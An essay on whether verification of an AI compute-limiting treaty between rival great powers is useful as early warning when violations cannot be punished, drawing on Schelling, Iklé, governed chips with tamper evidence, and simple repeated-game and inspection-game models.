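# Verification as early warning between rival powers that cannot punish each other

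## Why detection might matter when nobody can punish

Verification, in arms control, means finding out whether another state is keeping an agreement. People usually justify it on the grounds that a government that detects cheating can punish it. That justification is weaker between great powers, because nobody may be strong enough to punish them. In the early 1960s Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, argued that detection is still useful because the side that has kept the agreement can then stop restraining itself. Proposals to limit the development of artificial intelligence by treaty raise the same problem.

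Two hypothetical great powers, A and B, agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Both put safeguards on their AI chips that limit or report what the chips are doing, and both admit inspectors. B's inspectors then find that somebody has tampered with the safeguards on several thousand chips in one of A's data centres. B protests, and A either denies everything or admits it and carries on. A doesn't have to obey any court, the UN Security Council can't act, and no coalition of other states is strong enough to punish A.

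No agreement like this exists yet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would begin regular talks. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian state agency Sputnik. With such a channel, each government chooses what to disclose about its own accidents. The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident notices but not comprehensive rules. Researchers have for some time studied the harder case, in which rivals check each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*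 as an answer to how Washington and Beijing would do this under a bilateral AI agreement, and they assume that the people trying to defeat the checks work for well-resourced states.

### Why A gets away with it

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto enforcement measures, including those aimed at itself. A permanent member can also use its veto after losing in court. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in a case brought by Nicaragua, and the United States then vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. Force is a worse option, because A has nuclear weapons and an attack heavy enough to compel it might lead to the destruction of B's cities. The remaining option, sanctions, would hurt A, but an economy of its size sells things its rivals need and buys much of what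 they make, so A can retaliate and can probably endure the sanctions.

Much weaker states have held out against penalties too. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group, studied a set of historical violators, including North Korea, and compared, among other things, how they resisted penalties.

Two states are *peer rivals*, in the sense used here, when neither can impose a penalty the other would have to accept. Each can still do the other plenty of harm, but not enough to force a violator back into compliance.

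### What B gains from knowing

Even if B cannot punish A, detection helps B, mostly by giving it time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's forbidden computation takes six months and that B could do the same in the same time. If B's inspectors find the tampering in month two and B starts at once, B finishes in month eight, two months behind A. Without inspectors, B learns the truth only when A uses the new model, say in month nine, and finishes in month fifteen, nine months behind A.

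B's action in this example is a *response in kind*, in which it drops the restraint that A dropped and adds no penalty. B also has other options, some of them easier. It can harden the computer networks that A's model might attack, move its own most valuable models somewhere safer, or tell its allies what it has found. B would have done all of these things earlier if it had known earlier.

Lists of verification's purposes tend to omit early warning or give it little prominence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) named two purposes: deterring violations by a credible threat of discovery, and building confidence by showing compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both and adds a third, detecting non-compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the same three and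 says detection is crucial "to inform enforcement". A reader could naturally conclude from this that detection has no purpose when nobody can punish violations.

Detection can serve punishment, deterrence or warning, but each requires something more. Punishment requires somebody able to impose a penalty, which peer rivals lack. Deterrence requires the would-be violator to expect some loss. Warning requires only that B be free to change its own behaviour, which it can do without A's consent, a vote or a coalition.

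Deterrence falls between the other two. Some of it remains without a penalty, because a violator that expects its rival to find out and follow suit can expect to gain only a head start. If the head start is short, cheating may not be worth the trouble. But the violator has little to fear from a rival that finds out late or hesitates, so deterrence depends on early warning and a prompt response. Fred Iklé, another strategist of Schelling's time, raised roughly this concern about what happens after detection.

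The American government has long used a standard for verification that suits early warning better than punishment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has judged a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset any resulting threat. This standard doesn't require punishing violators or detecting violations too small to matter militarily.

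Harack and colleagues appear to disagree, since they write that states need both verification and enforcement to escape a social dilemma. Their model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating in any single round, though both do better if both cooperate throughout. Cooperation can last if each player expects that cheating now will leave it worse off later. In the usual version, the only penalty is that the other player stops cooperating, with no judge or fine involved. Peer rivals are capable of enforcement in this limited sense, because each can respond in kind. Harack and colleagues also observe that recognizing cheating and responding to it quickly can sustain cooperation even between fairly impatient players.

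The game fits this case badly because it assumes further rounds, and one violation might give A a *decisive lead*, one too large for B to offset. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) treats mutual warning between the United States and China as a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities but a useful one. It concedes, however, that a large enough lead in frontier AI might confer a durable first-mover advantage. B's freedom to stop cooperating would then be worth very little.

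### Chips and training runs

The inspectors in the example were looking at chips because AI models are trained on them. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A *training run* is the long computation, on many chips at once, that sets these weights. The system predicts something about a piece of data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

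The arithmetic is simple and most of it can be done in parallel, so it suits chips that perform many multiplications at once. The first such chips were graphics processors, and later ones are more specialised. Harack and colleagues call the performance gap between them and general-purpose hardware "dramatic". When they wrote, the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create. Those figures have probably grown since. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

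During a training run, the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers pack them into big buildings with fast internal links, heavy power supplies and cooling. A monitor can find such a building and count the chips in it. Chip supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. An inspector can't track the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, in these ways because anyone who has them can copy them.

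Once the training run ends, A has a model file that it can copy and store anywhere. A violation is a large industrial operation that uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat only during the run and the preparation for it. Daley defends monitoring at this stage because a large run can leave evidence before the model is complete.

The amount of computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out one large run together over a network, and a state that wanted to hide its run would have strong reason to try this. A treaty that limits training runs therefore covers one important route to a more capable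 model, but not every route.

### Preventing tampering and revealing it

A *governed chip* is an AI chip fitted with or kept under safeguards that limit or report its use. Some safeguards check the chip's location by timing the signals it exchanges with servers at known places, which shows roughly how far away it can be. Others track what the chip is doing, usually through *attestation*, a report on the chip's identity, state, location or use that the chip signs cryptographically with a secret key stored inside it.

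A safeguard can also restrict how chips are used. Scher and Thiergart find one such scheme especially promising. It would link chips tightly in groups of, say, 128, and give each group only a thin connection to the outside, with enough bandwidth to send answers to users but too little for a large training run. They also discuss a secure companion processor that would sit beside the AI chip, save snapshots of its memory, and help a verifier compare them with the work the owner declared.

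If A's engineers extract the secret key from a chip, they can sign false reports that make the chip seem to be somewhere it isn't.

A safeguard can make such an attack fail, or it can make sure B finds out about it. A wax seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a letter, but it lets the recipient see that somebody has. The broken wax is an example of *tamper evidence*, which means traces or signals showing that someone has interfered with a safeguard, whether or not the safeguard stopped them.

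Making the attack fail is hard when the attacker is a great power that owns the building, keeps the chips for years and can set a national laboratory to work on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved, and judges the relevant features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. One side may also distrust the company that designed or made the chips. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree about whether hardware checks between states could work. Optimists estimate that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

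B doesn't need the vault for warning. Some seals are very simple. Harack and colleagues mention identifying individual chips with adhesive glitter and photographs, if occasional physical inspections are enough. In its *Summary* of the study by Scher and Thiergart, who both worked there, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes examining chips for tampering among the jobs that visiting inspectors could take on almost immediately, given access. Harack and colleagues also describe a sealed container of chips whose sensors transmit continuously, a more elaborate idea that they regard as highly speculative. A could cut the transmission at any time, but B would notice, and the treaty could require A to bring in for reinspection any container that had stopped transmitting.

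Some attacks on seals go unnoticed. If A steals a key without leaving a trace, the false reports look just like true ones. A broken seal shows that somebody interfered with a safeguard, or possibly that a sensor failed, but not whether A has begun a forbidden run. B has to work that out from other evidence, probably in a hurry.

### When a warning is worth having

A discovery is useful as a warning only if it arrives early enough, B believes it, and B can act on it.

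The *detection delay* is the time from the start of the violation until B has evidence of it. The *response delay* is the time from the start of the violation until B's response begins, so it includes the detection delay and the time B's government then takes to act. The *lead time* is how long B has, when the warning comes, before A's advantage grows too large for B to offset. B has what Daley calls "information, not a warning" if inspectors find the tampering after A has trained its model and copied it.

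B will find it hard to decide whether to believe the evidence, because A will have an innocent explanation, perhaps a faulty batch of sensors, and it may be true. If B drops its own restraint over a fault, it ruins a working treaty for no reason, but if it waits for certainty, the run continues in the meantime. Officials who never liked the treaty will find the evidence conclusive, while those who negotiated it may want another inspection before B responds.

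Early warning also helps B only if B can act on it. The arithmetic above optimistically assumed that B began its own run on the day of the discovery. But B's chips are under safeguards too, and may be scattered across many sites or busy with other work. B also needs electricity, engineers and a decision by its leaders. If all that took five months, B would finish seven months behind A instead of two. How much damage a seven-month delay would do depends on how fast AI is advancing at the time.

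## The strategic argument from Schelling and Iklé

In the autumn of 1960, as far as anyone could tell, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons. No treaty obliged them to stop, and neither had a right to inspect the other's territory. Thomas Schelling made this informal halt a central example in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an article he wrote that year. Daedalus published it in an issue on arms control (Daedalus 1960) and later reprinted it (Schelling 2005). Schelling was looking for what could hold two enemies to an understanding that nobody could adjudicate or enforce.

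### Restraint on condition

Schelling starts from the danger that a nuclear war might ruin both superpowers. Both therefore gained if neither had much to win by striking first, and if there were fewer false alarms. He adds that they shared a more ordinary interest in saving the money each side spent on things that cancelled out when both did them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1960) he put the same idea in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Most interesting international conflicts, he wrote, are "variable-sum games", in which the two sides' gains don't add up to a fixed total, so more for one need not mean less for the other. This idea was apparently new even to some specialists. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was writing a book on disarmament.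 Strachey confessed that he had always thought conflict and common interest could be separated.

A shared interest of this kind doesn't require either side to trust the other. Schelling thought that pretending to trust might even get in the way, because it takes a clear head to see what one has in common with an enemy. He suggested that ancient despots may have understood this better than modern governments. They exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. They even swapped spies on purpose, accepting a kind of inspection so that each court received information it could believe.

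In Schelling's account, the test moratorium worked because each government made its own restraint depend on the other's. Each gave up what it would have learned from further tests partly because the other was doing the same, and each would probably resume testing if the other did. Schelling called the expectation "that each will abstain only if the other does" the main sanction of an arms-control agreement, where a sanction is whatever gives the parties a reason to comply. A government that breaks the moratorium can expect to lose the other side's restraint, and the injured party can impose that loss alone by resuming its own tests.

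He granted that such an arrangement is tentative and conditional (the Soviet Union did resume testing the following year), but he thought the same might be true of a signed treaty. Near the end of the article, while discussing how two governments might stop a nuclear war, he remarked that retaliatory weapons are the only weapons two major powers can use to enforce promises from each other, which is close to the position of peer rivals.

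A distinction Schelling drew some years later helps explain why resuming one's own programme is easier than it may sound. In *Arms and Influence* (Schelling 1966), he separated deterrence, or persuading an opponent not to start something, from compellence, or making the opponent act, for instance by stopping what it is already doing. Compellence is harder because the side making the threat has to move first, set a deadline, and keep up the pressure until the other gives way. If state B, in the earlier example, tried to make state A halt a forbidden training run, it would have to compel a government that had already decided to take the risk. B can resume its own training without waiting for A to yield.

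Schelling observes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implied promise not to destroy him if he complies. The threat to resume is milder, but it also needs such a promise. A has a reason to keep abstaining only if it expects B to keep abstaining in return. If B resumes because a sensor failed, or because its generals wanted to resume anyway, A gains nothing by having abstained.

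### What each side has to see

If each side abstains only as long as the other does, each has to find out whether the other is abstaining. This need connects Schelling's sanction to a case for verification, though his 1960 article leaves most of that step to the reader. His own example, the test moratorium, involved no inspection. He conceded that the United States couldn't be sure the Soviet Union had kept the moratorium, but he thought it likely that it had, "except possibly for the most easily disguised tests".

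Conditional restraint can therefore rest on what each side can observe from outside. This suited nuclear testing fairly well, because foreign instruments can detect the tremors and debris from a large explosion. Opening the casing of an AI chip in a closed building produces no such signals, so an agreement on governed chips would need inspectors and tamper evidence to make tampering visible.

Governments wanted inspection for this protective purpose from the beginning of the nuclear age. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, quotes a joint statement of November 1945 in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada asked for safeguards "to protect complying states against the hazards of violations and evasions". This wording gives priority to protecting states that comply and doesn't mention punishing those that cheat. Finkelstein himself writes that detection gives the victim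 "an opportunity to seek redress". He considers perfect inspection unobtainable and thinks governments should ask whether an imperfect system would leave them worse off than no agreement.

He also describes an unending race between methods of detection and evasion. Schelling had just seen an example. Between two conferences on policing a test ban, somebody worked out "decoupling", a way of muffling an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, which made the ban look harder to police. Schelling advised his readers to expect this kind of development every time.

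A rival must also be able to interpret easily what it sees. One of Schelling's examples of unwritten restraint is that each side's patrolling bombers apparently stayed behind certain lines, which the other side could recognise and to some extent monitor. He argued that limits of this kind survive when they are simple and all-or-nothing. A complete halt to testing was more likely to last than one in which each side chose its own permitted yields, altitudes and locations, because ambiguous behaviour would gradually weaken the selective version. *Arms and Influence* illustrates the problem with a parent who tells a child not to go into the water. The child puts only his feet in, and before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

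By this standard, a ceiling on computation is a poor limit because it is a matter of degree and the parties can argue about how to count. A ban on tampering with the safeguards on any chip is much closer to what Schelling recommended. It gives B something definite to look for, and B can object to the first few tampered chips without having to prove that a forbidden run is under way.

Schelling also saw a use for information that doesn't depend on an agreement. He imagined two countries that each feel safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. Suppose B has 100 missiles and A has 150. If B knows this, it can stop building. If B knows only that A has somewhere between 100 and 400, it will want more than 200 to be safe, and A then has a reason to build as well. Neither side's actual stockpile called for this race, which started only because B didn't know how many missiles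 A had. Schelling thought the Soviet Union might even prefer Washington to know the truth, if the alternative was an American crash programme to counter missiles that didn't exist.

Evidence good enough to reassure an enemy may also help him attack. For example, an inspector who counts missiles learns where they are. Schelling adds in a footnote that a side which opens itself to inspection gives up the chance to bluff and the chance to gain a dominant lead in secret. He calls such losses "the price of arms control". For A and B, preventing a secret lead would be the purpose of the agreement, and a government that refused to give up that chance would give its rival reason to suspect that it wanted such a lead.

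He meant some of the inspection he proposed for emergencies. Inspectors already living in the other country, with their own means of reporting home, could reach the scene of an accident or a suspicious movement within hours and establish what had happened. He pointed out that once a crisis had begun, there might be no time to choose inspectors, brief them and fly them in. Inspectors already in place can clear an innocent government as well as expose a guilty one, which matters to B when A blames a faulty batch of sensors.

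### Cheating when both sides hold little

Schelling was unenthusiastic about deep disarmament, partly for a reason that affects how much warning a rival needs. He argued that an advantage may be easier to gain when both sides have few weapons, so cheating has greater consequences. Fifty extra hidden missiles make little difference if two countries have 1,000 each, but might decide a war if they have 10 each. He concluded that arms races could become more violent the lower the level from which they start. He thought the danger was greatest where science advances quickly but unevenly and each country thinks of itself as "nearly naked".

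His evidence was the American reaction to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. He found the reaction strikingly complacent. His best explanation was that existing arsenals gave so much security that neither a single achievement nor a shift of "a year or two" in the two countries' timetables could upset the balance. This is a guess about the national mood, and other observers remember more alarm. Even without this evidence, though, the same delay can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the delayed side already has.

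A country that limits its training runs keeps its chips, power stations and engineers, whereas a country that has scrapped its missiles must rebuild factories before it can rebuild missiles. B can therefore resume training sooner than a disarmed state could rearm, but so can A, and A chooses when to start. Schelling's warning would apply more strongly if the treaty also required both sides to give up most of their chips, because a small hidden stock would then be a large share of what remained. It would apply less strongly if B already had models good enough to defend its networks and run its laboratories while it caught up.

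### "After detection, what?"

Fred Iklé wrote the memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements: Deterrence vs. Detection* (Iklé 1960) at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. Its main claim is that the risk of detection alone will not deter a violator, who must also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Iklé examined four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration.

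Iklé developed the argument in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Roberts (2001) quotes and reassesses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. He complained that governments were putting great effort into detecting violations and very little into deciding what they would do afterwards. A state planning to cheat would think about both. Even if it expected inspectors to catch it, it might go ahead because it believed it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response.

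He put little weight on world opinion, because "memory is so short". He expected economic and political sanctions to work better against cautious violators than against adventurous ones, who are presumably the greater worry. He also foresaw that the injured government might lose interest in its own sanctions. By the time it has the evidence, the evasion is an accomplished fact, and the government may not want to endanger other policies towards the violator that it considers more promising. International organisations could help keep up the pressure, but a clever violator could exploit their weaknesses too.

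That left military measures, and Iklé thought a response in kind was not enough to deter cheating. If the worst that can happen to a cheater is that the other side restores the balance, he faces a bet of "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wins if nobody notices or the injured side fails to react, and otherwise he is no worse off than he would have been with no agreement.

"Even" can mean two things here. Roberts describes restorative measures as a return to the military situation before the agreement, while Iklé, in his memorandum, refers to the situation that would have existed without one. The two are the same if technology stands still, but they are far apart if it moves quickly, because the weapons a country had when it signed would then be obsolete. A response in kind also does not automatically restore the situation Iklé describes. B regains its freedom when it drops its restraint,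 but A already has a head start equal to B's response delay. The coin may therefore be better for the cheater than Iklé said, since "tails" can leave him somewhat ahead.

To change the odds, he wanted punitive measures that would leave the violator worse off than if there had never been an agreement. He thought a violation should settle any doubt about the violator's intentions, and that the injured country should then stop relying on negotiated restraint and spend heavily on arms. A government tempted by a short-term gain would have to consider that it might provoke its rival into becoming a stronger competitor for the next twenty years. He ruled out military punishment such as bombing because the two superpowers were approaching the point at which each could destroy the other.

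Iklé called such punishment a "double sacrifice" for the country imposing it, which must carry a heavier defence burden and risk a sharper military competition. He expected part of the public to resist any military response because it would raise the danger of nuclear war. Roberts finds him clearly pessimistic about whether democratic governments would carry out the punishment.

Iklé's remedy has another weakness when the two sides are peers, because building faster punishes A only if A can't keep up. An American in 1961 could reasonably hope that his country would outspend the Soviet Union in a long race. But if A can match whatever B adds, both spend more, neither falls behind, and B has punished itself as much as A. Peers are therefore left mostly with restoration, which Iklé thought inadequate.

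### Whether the violator minds an open race

Most of the dispute is about whether a possible violator compares cheating with having no agreement, as in the coin toss, or with having an agreement that both sides keep, as in Schelling's argument.

An example with invented values shows how detection and punishment affect whether A complies. Suppose an open race is worth 0 to A, a lead that B never notices is worth 10, and mutual restraint is worth *R*. If A cheats, B detects the violation and responds with probability *p*. A then gets *D*, which is 0 if B only restores the balance and, say, −5 if B can also punish. Otherwise, A gets 10. A does better by complying when *R* > *pD* + 10(1 − *p*), which is equivalent to *p* > (10 − *R*)/(10 − *D*).

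| What mutual restraint is worth to A | Chance of detection needed if B only restores the balance | Chance needed if B can also punish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (clearly better than a race) | above 60% | above 40% |
| 0 (no better than a race) | no chance is high enough | above 67% |
| −1 (worse than a race) | no chance is high enough | above 73% |

Schelling's argument holds in the top row, where a violator values mutual restraint and would lose it if B responded in kind. Decent inspection can deter such a violator without any penalty. Iklé is right about the lower rows, where the violator doesn't mind an open race. Even perfect inspection won't deter that state unless somebody can punish it. The figures assume that B responds soon enough to leave the race even. If B responded late, A would keep part of its lead, and deterrence would require a higher chance of detection.

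A state in the lower rows might sign so that it can cheat while the treaty slows B down. Roberts writes that the record since 1961 amply demonstrates that some states enter agreements intending to break them. A state can also move from the top row to a lower one after signing. New leaders may take over, or A's researchers may find a better training method and persuade their government that it would now win a race. B's inspectors can't observe how much A still values the treaty, even though they can count chips.

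There is some historical reason to doubt that the superpowers favoured mutual restraint as much as Schelling supposed. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, Gavin (2026) criticises the idea of "strategic stability" that grew out of Schelling's work, roughly a condition in which neither side could gain by striking first. He disputes the premise in Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that military technology and military expectations were a main determinant of the likelihood of war. He finds little evidence that surprise attack, accident or arms racing has caused modern wars, and he thinks strategists misread both the July 1914 crisis and Pearl Harbor.

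That criticism, even if correct, does not weaken the argument about reciprocity. Conditional restraint requires only that both governments prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which they might do just to save money, whatever they believe about the causes of war.

Other parts of Gavin's essay weaken Schelling's argument more. He reports that Richard Nixon, who signed the first treaties limiting strategic arms in 1972, wanted nuclear superiority and didn't accept the theory of stability behind them. Both superpowers kept to the agreed numbers and then began what Gavin considers a more expensive race in quality, with more accurate, stealthier and more mobile weapons. He also cites a large Pentagon history, based on documents that remain classified, which largely ruled out arms racing as an explanation for what each side built. If the Soviet Union and the United States mostly built weapons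 for their own internal reasons, a threat by one to resume building if the other did would have had less influence than Schelling thought.

Still, both sides accepted the numerical limits. Nixon's treaties are evidence that a government can prefer restraint in one area and competition in a related one. An AI agreement could go the same way, with both powers respecting a cap on training while racing to get more out of each permitted run. Gavin is also right that the United States had purposes a stable balance didn't serve, above all protecting West Germany against larger conventional forces. Those purposes influenced Schelling too. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he sent President Kennedy a paper on using a few nuclear weapons to frighten Moscow into backing down, which is hard to reconcile with calming the competition.

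One of Gavin's examples suggests that a state warned of a rival's weapons programme may do best not to respond in kind. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was spending heavily on Galosh, a missile defence system that few American experts expected to work. Gavin wonders whether Washington should have encouraged the waste. Early warning would still have been valuable, because it could have saved the United States from copying a mistake.

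Iklé's objection applies to deterrence but not to the other benefit of detection, which is that early discovery shortens A's lead. That benefit remains even if A belongs in the bottom row of the table and nothing B can do will stop it from cheating. Iklé could fairly answer that a government gains nothing from knowing early if it won't act. His doubts about political will also apply to a response in kind, though with less force, because resuming training requires no double sacrifice. B's leaders would still have to admit that the agreement they signed has failed.

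### Roberts's second look

Forty years after Iklé's article, Roberts thought governments were in some ways better prepared. By 2001 the United States had joined more than thirty arms-control measures. Several had standing bodies to handle complaints, such as the Standing Consultative Commission that the superpowers set up in 1972. The Security Council had taken on a role in enforcement that Iklé had hardly anticipated, and officials had learned something about when sanctions work.

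Much of this improvement depended on who the violators were. The worst cases in 2001 were Iraq and North Korea, "not peer competitors", and Roberts says such cases therefore lend themselves to some joint international action. He also put pre-emptive strikes back on the list of possible responses, for a world no longer dominated by mutual assured destruction. Those gains disappear against a peer rival with a veto and a nuclear arsenal. Even against weaker states, Roberts found few examples of anyone restoring compliance, except where the violator's regime had changed.

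Roberts noticed that the accuser has to be believed, a difficulty Iklé hadn't foreseen. Several American accusations had gone badly. The Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, known as "Yellow Rain", failed to convince many allies and damaged trust in later evidence. Roberts suspects that some governments found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to commit to punitive measures. This is a serious obstacle to punishment by a coalition. It matters less to a state that intends only to change its own behaviour, because it has to convince only itself, though Roberts shows that even this can be hard. In Washington, one camp treated every alleged breach as proof that arms control was a delusion, while the other assumed that the people making the allegations were acting in bad faith.

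Roberts's most awkward case for Schelling is biological weapons. The United States gave up its biological arsenal unilaterally in 1969, and Roberts is confident that it would not rebuild one in answer to Russian cheating, because it saw little or no value in retaliating in kind. American restraint didn't depend on Russian restraint, so Russia could cheat without fear of losing it, and the main sanction was missing.

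AI agreements could have the same weakness. If B limits its training only because A does, its threat to resume is believable. But if B signed because it feared losing control of very capable models, including its own, its leaders may see answering A's violation with another dangerous training run as a second disaster. A might count on that reluctance. B would then have to rely on protective steps such as better network security. Roberts similarly gives defensive countermeasures a large place in his discussion of biological and chemical weapons.

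The phrase "deterrence by detection" has recently returned with a different meaning. In 2021 General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, proposed that the United States could deter its rivals by convincing them that it would see whatever they did and tell the world. Trachtenberg (2026) calls this "a mirage" in a 2023 article reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy collection *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*. He cites a Soviet radar and a Russian missile that broke treaties and, above all, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which went ahead even though Washington had published an unusually large amount of intelligence about the preparations.

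Berger's proposal relies on publicity, the consequence that Iklé dismissed in 1961, so its failure over Ukraine is weak evidence about a rival that responds by dropping its own restraint. Trachtenberg doesn't consider that kind of response. He accepts that publishing intelligence can help allies agree on what to do, and he cites officials who said it had forced Russia to change its tactics. Much of his article criticizes how Washington used the time it had. Washington declined to impose sanctions before the attack and then sent advanced weapons slowly. A few days before the invasion, the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who had heard the warnings many times, asked Western governments what they were waiting for.

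## What formal models say about delay and response

Schelling and Iklé disagreed about whether the threat of a renewed race deters cheating, but neither specified how soon the injured side has to respond. Game theorists can specify this by modeling the agreement as a game that A and B repeat every quarter.

### How much delay restraint can survive

Each quarter, each side either keeps to the limit or cheats. Let *c* be A's payoff from a quarter of mutual restraint, *t* its payoff from a quarter of cheating while B holds back, and *p* its payoff from a quarter of open racing, with *t* > *c* > *p*. A discounts later payoffs, multiplying their value by a factor *d* between 0 and 1 for each quarter of delay.

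Suppose B responds in kind *k* quarters after the cheating starts, and both sides then race for good. In the terms used earlier, *k* is the response delay. If A never cheats, its payoffs add up to *c* + *cd* + *cd*² + … = *c*/(1 − *d*). If it cheats, it gets *t* for *k* quarters and *p* in every quarter after that, which adds up to [*t*(1 − *dᵏ*) + *pdᵏ*]/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

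*c* ≥ *t*(1 − *dᵏ*) + *pdᵏ*, or equivalently *dᵏ* ≥ (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *p*).

The top of the fraction is A's extra gain per quarter before B responds to the cheating, and the bottom is A's loss per quarter after B responds. The longer B takes, the later that loss comes and the less A cares about it, which is why *dᵏ* shrinks as *k* grows.

With *c* = 3 and *p* = 1, the longest delays that restraint survives are as follows.

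| Payoff from cheating unanswered | *dᵏ* must be at least | Longest delay if *d* = 0.9 | Longest delay if *d* = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 5 | 0.50 | 6 quarters | 22 quarters |
| *t* = 10 | 0.78 | 2 quarters | 8 quarters |

The discount factor *d* covers both a government's impatience and the chance that the agreement collapses for some unrelated reason. A government with *d* = 0.9 values a benefit a year away at about two-thirds of the same benefit today, which seems too impatient for a great power if impatience is the only cause. But if impatience alone gives a discount factor of 0.97 and the government sees a 7% chance of collapse every quarter, *d* is about 0.9.

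If *c* equals *p*, the fraction is 1 and no delay is short enough, because any delay makes *dᵏ* less than 1. This is an algebraic version of Iklé's objection.

At the other extreme, A might prefer mutual restraint even to cheating that goes unanswered. The fraction is then negative, and B can take as long as it likes to respond. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a "trust dilemma" of roughly this kind, in which each state races mainly because it fears that the other will. Verification reassures such states without changing their payoffs, and either would still defect if the other did. No model can establish whether a given government has these preferences.

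### When a head start ends the game

Suppose instead that a head start of *m* quarters gives A a decisive lead. B's response then matters only if it begins before the *m* quarters are up, because a later one can't hurt A and so can't deter it. An extra quarter of delay makes cheating slightly more attractive in the repeated game, but here it loses B the whole contest if it pushes the response past that deadline.

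With *d* = 0.9, *m* = 4 and *t* = 5, restraint would survive a delay of six quarters in the repeated game, but B now has to respond within three. With *t* = 10, A is tempted to cheat once the delay exceeds two quarters. If B takes three, A cheats and profits from its head start, but B resumes racing before the lead becomes decisive, so inspections save B from losing even though they fail to deter A.

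In practice, nobody would know *m*. Suppose B always responds after two quarters, and A thinks there is some chance that a two-quarter lead would be decisive. Let a decisive lead be worth 10 a quarter to A from then on. With *t* = 5, *c* = 3 and *p* = 1, permanent restraint is worth 30 in total. Cheating is worth 17.6 if the lead isn't decisive and 90.5 if it is. A therefore does better by cheating if it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above about 17%. So a response fast enough to deter A comfortably in the repeated game may not deter a government that sees a modest chance of winning outright.

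*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly uses a simple model of a race between two major states or blocs. In this model, the most stable agreement is the one under which defecting first adds the least to a state or bloc's probability of winning. The paper is about building rules into chips, and it warns that agreements with verification alone could become unstable if important states believed that a sudden defection would pay. This objection applies to tamper evidence, which leaves A physically able to defect. How serious it is depends on how much of A's head start remains after B responds.

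*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a signalling game to model a state, A, that may gain a decisive advantage over its rival, B. Once A has that advantage, what happens to B depends on how A chooses to use it. A tries to convince B in advance that it won't exploit the advantage, because otherwise B might start a preventive conflict while it still can. A warning that reaches B before A has the advantage can therefore also prompt an attack.

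Large, settled nuclear arsenals fit the repeated game fairly well, because a few hidden missiles hardly matter and both sides can expect to be rivals next year whatever happens this year. The game with a decisive lead better fits the nearly disarmed world that worried Schelling. AI could fit either game. If a better model brings its owner mainly profits and a modest military advantage that a rival can copy within months, the repeated game is a reasonable guide. If A can use the model to speed up work on the next one, or to break into the systems B needs to catch up, the game with a decisive lead fits better. The same two powers might also move from one game to the other while their treaty is in force.

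### Inspectors who miss things

The models so far assume that B always finds out. In *inspection games*, the inspector can look at only part of what matters. Mathematicians have worked on these games since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of the subject. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may have an interest in violating.

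Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the basic arms-control model. The inspected state gets a payoff of 0 if it complies, *g* if it cheats undetected, and −*b* if it is caught and sanctioned. It complies if its chance of escaping detection is below *b*/(*b* + *g*). If the sanction is as large as the gain, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations to deter cheating. If it is a ninth as large, they have to catch more than 90%. With no sanction, the threshold is zero, and even a state certain to be caught does no worse by cheating than by complying.

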